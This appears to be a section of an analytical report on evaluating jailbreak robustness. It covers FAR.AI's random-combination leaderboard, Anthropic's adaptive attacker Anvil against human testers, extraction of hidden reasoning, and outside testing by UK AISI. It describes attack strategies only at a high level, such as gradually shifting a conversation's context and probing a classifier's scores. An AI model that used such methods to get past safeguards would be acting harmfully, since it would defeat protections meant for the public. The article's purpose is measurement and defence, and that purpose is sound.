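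Attempts within one conversation affect each other too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a model may respond well at first and then give harmful information as the user gradually changes the context. A test that sends single prompts would miss this. Repeated attempts can also work against the attacker, because a developer who bans accounts after repeated flags may stop the attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

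It is better to test robustness by running an attack and measuring what each success costs. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

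These costs depend heavily on who is searching. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. The expert did well in the same domains as random search, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for these models the leaderboard gives a minimum cost instead of an estimate. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The leaderboard's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could work without the search finding any.

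The test may also have undercounted successes, because the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If it missed successful replies at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard that does not guarantee security, and it left out adaptive attacks because of their cost.

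### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic has published a direct comparison between its adaptive attacker, Anvil, and people. Anvil runs several independent copies of Claude against a protected model, and each copy adjusts its requests to the replies it gets. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, gives the results that Anthropic announced on 13 November 2026, and the table shows the main ones.

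| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: best result on 24 pairs of question and classifier | 0 wins, 1 tie | 23 wins, 1 tie |
| Hacking: pairs of task and model broken | 2 of 22 tried | 24 of 24 |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

In the biology test, Anvil and the human participants faced the same eight questions and the same three generations of production classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the human results came from bounty programmes between April and September 2026, and Anvil took 24 to 48 hours while the bounties took weeks to months. In one programme, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others.

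Comparing systems by elapsed time favors those that run many sessions at once. Comparing them by number of requests is fairer, and 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests. But request counts don't include the computing power Anvil uses to plan each request.

The hacking result depends on which attacks count as successes. The outside experts reported 11, but Anthropic rejected nine because a model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run some of the attack code. Excluding those nine is reasonable when measuring how well one model's safeguards work. But a criminal would have no reason to avoid using other models, so the experts' original count may be closer to what a capable team could achieve in practice.

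Anthropic tested whether attackers could extract the hidden reasoning that its models normally keep from users. Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests as the human experts to get its first substantial leak. This headline ratio compares only two events, the first such leak on each side. If each request had a constant chance of success, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 12 to 4,500 (a 90% interval). Anvil was almost certainly more efficient, but the figure of 235 is unreliable. A more convincing result is that Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks within about 102,200 requests. The worst leaks obtained by Anvil and by the human experts were about equally severe.

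Anvil probably had better information than an outside attacker would. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil has them. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, so some of its speed may come from what people had already found. These advantages make Anvil a harder test for the classifier, which is what a developer wants, but they also make comparing it with people less fair.

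Testing with a weak attacker can make safeguards look more robust than they are. With similar budgets, the older system completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks and Anvil completed 118. A developer who had only the older system would have concluded that the safeguards held on the other 49 tasks, and would have been wrong about at least 43 of them.

Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from Anvil and from human testers into 54 kinds. Thirty kinds appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human testers' and six only in Anvil's. Anvil usually scored higher on the shared kinds, and the six that only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Still, a developer who replaced human testers with Anvil could miss a third of the kinds in the sample. Some of those 18 may have been weak because the testers ran out of time, and a more persistent attacker could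 perhaps improve them.

The hacking tests also show why attempts per success needs a baseline. With safeguards off, most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages, because the tasks are hard. With safeguards on, they took 1,000 to 10,000. The safeguards multiplied the number of messages needed by up to 28 times, and that multiple measures the protection better than the total does.

An outsider could not easily build a copy of Anvil on the public version of Claude. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, the safeguards blocked 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. However, an attacker could still use a different company's model or one with public weights.

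### One classifier measured three ways

Anthropic then used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifier that protects hidden reasoning. It replayed a fixed set of attacks, let Anvil adapt to each version and tracked extraction attempts in real traffic. The adaptive test measured how many requests Anvil sent before half of its test sessions had produced a substantial leak.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
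|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil's requests, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil's requests, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The miss rate on replays fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only three to three and a half times as many requests to break the newer versions. A miss rate and a request count are not strictly comparable. But a developer who saw only the replays would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when an adaptive attacker could still get through with a few thousand more requests.

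Successful extraction in real traffic fell by a factor of 2.3 for Opus 5, which is closer to the adaptive result than to the replay result. For Fable 5.1, it disappeared. Anthropic does not credit Anvil with the whole drop, because it changed several other safeguards over the same period. It claims only that better results against Anvil coincided with fewer successful extractions in real traffic, which is about as much as the data can support with so few versions and models to compare.

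A lower threshold could also explain part of the improvement, which is why each version's false-positive rate matters.

To make the adaptive test faster, Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. But the library stops being an independent test once developers use Anvil's findings to improve the classifier. Anvil is then the training attacker, and good results against it are open to the same doubts as in any other loop. The developer would then need another attacker, preferably one built on a different model.

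### What real traffic leaves out

A success rate measured in real traffic can cover only the attempts that the developer detects. Attacks that succeed without triggering any monitor are missing from both the successes and the total, and these are the ones the developer most needs to know about. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so earlier traffic figures presumably left that misuse out.

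The new method has gaps too. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier must also miss some harmful conversations, so the method's true recall could well be lower than 78%.

Some traffic may not pass through the classifier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. Nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. A refusal or attack rate calculated from the classifier's logs would not have revealed the problem.

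An attack success rate of 0% should be reported with the number of attempts. If none of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could still be about 3%. If none of 10,000 succeed, it is unlikely to exceed 0.03%. The success rate also depends on who is attacking, and that changes over time. If a stronger classifier drives casual attackers away, those who remain will be more skilled, and the success rate could rise even though the system has become safer. If the skilled attackers move to a competitor's model, the rate will fall even if the classifier hasn't improved.

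### Who does the testing

Most of the figures for frontier models, like those for GPT-Red, come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic set the goal for Anvil, ran the tests and judged that the goal had been met. Business Standard notes that developers still do much of the safety testing in-house. Companies choose which tests to publish, and outsiders usually can't repeat them. The results can still be true, and Anthropic's are unflattering to its own classifiers.

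Most of the outside evidence comes from UK AISI. It found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested for its Frontier AI Trends Report, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is real progress, and the figure may understate it, since the testers have presumably become more skilled too. But a few hours is still a small obstacle to someone planning a serious attack.

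More recent results are similar. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's then-newest chatbot and get it to give hacking tips. Penligent, a security vendor, says that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

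Soon afterward, FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on its leaderboard. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI's fixes and used only static attacks, whereas UK AISI's experts could adapt to what they saw. A reader who knew only the leaderboard result would probably be overconfident in the model.

Outside testers find more when developers give them more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers prototypes of its safeguards before release, along with versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. An unprotected version lets testers see how much the safeguards reduce the quality of a harmful answer, which they can't learn from the public product. But this testing depends on the developer's cooperation, and the public may learn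 the results only from the developer's documents.

Testers also lack a common way to measure jailbreaks. FAR.AI counts those that work on more than 75% of requests in a domain, Anthropic's bounty programmes grade answers by how detailed they are, and press reports often count any harmful answer as a break. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and has proposed its own framework. Until testers adopt a shared scale, nobody can tell whether a jailbreak that took UK AISI six hours is more or less worrying than one that cost FAR.AI $278.
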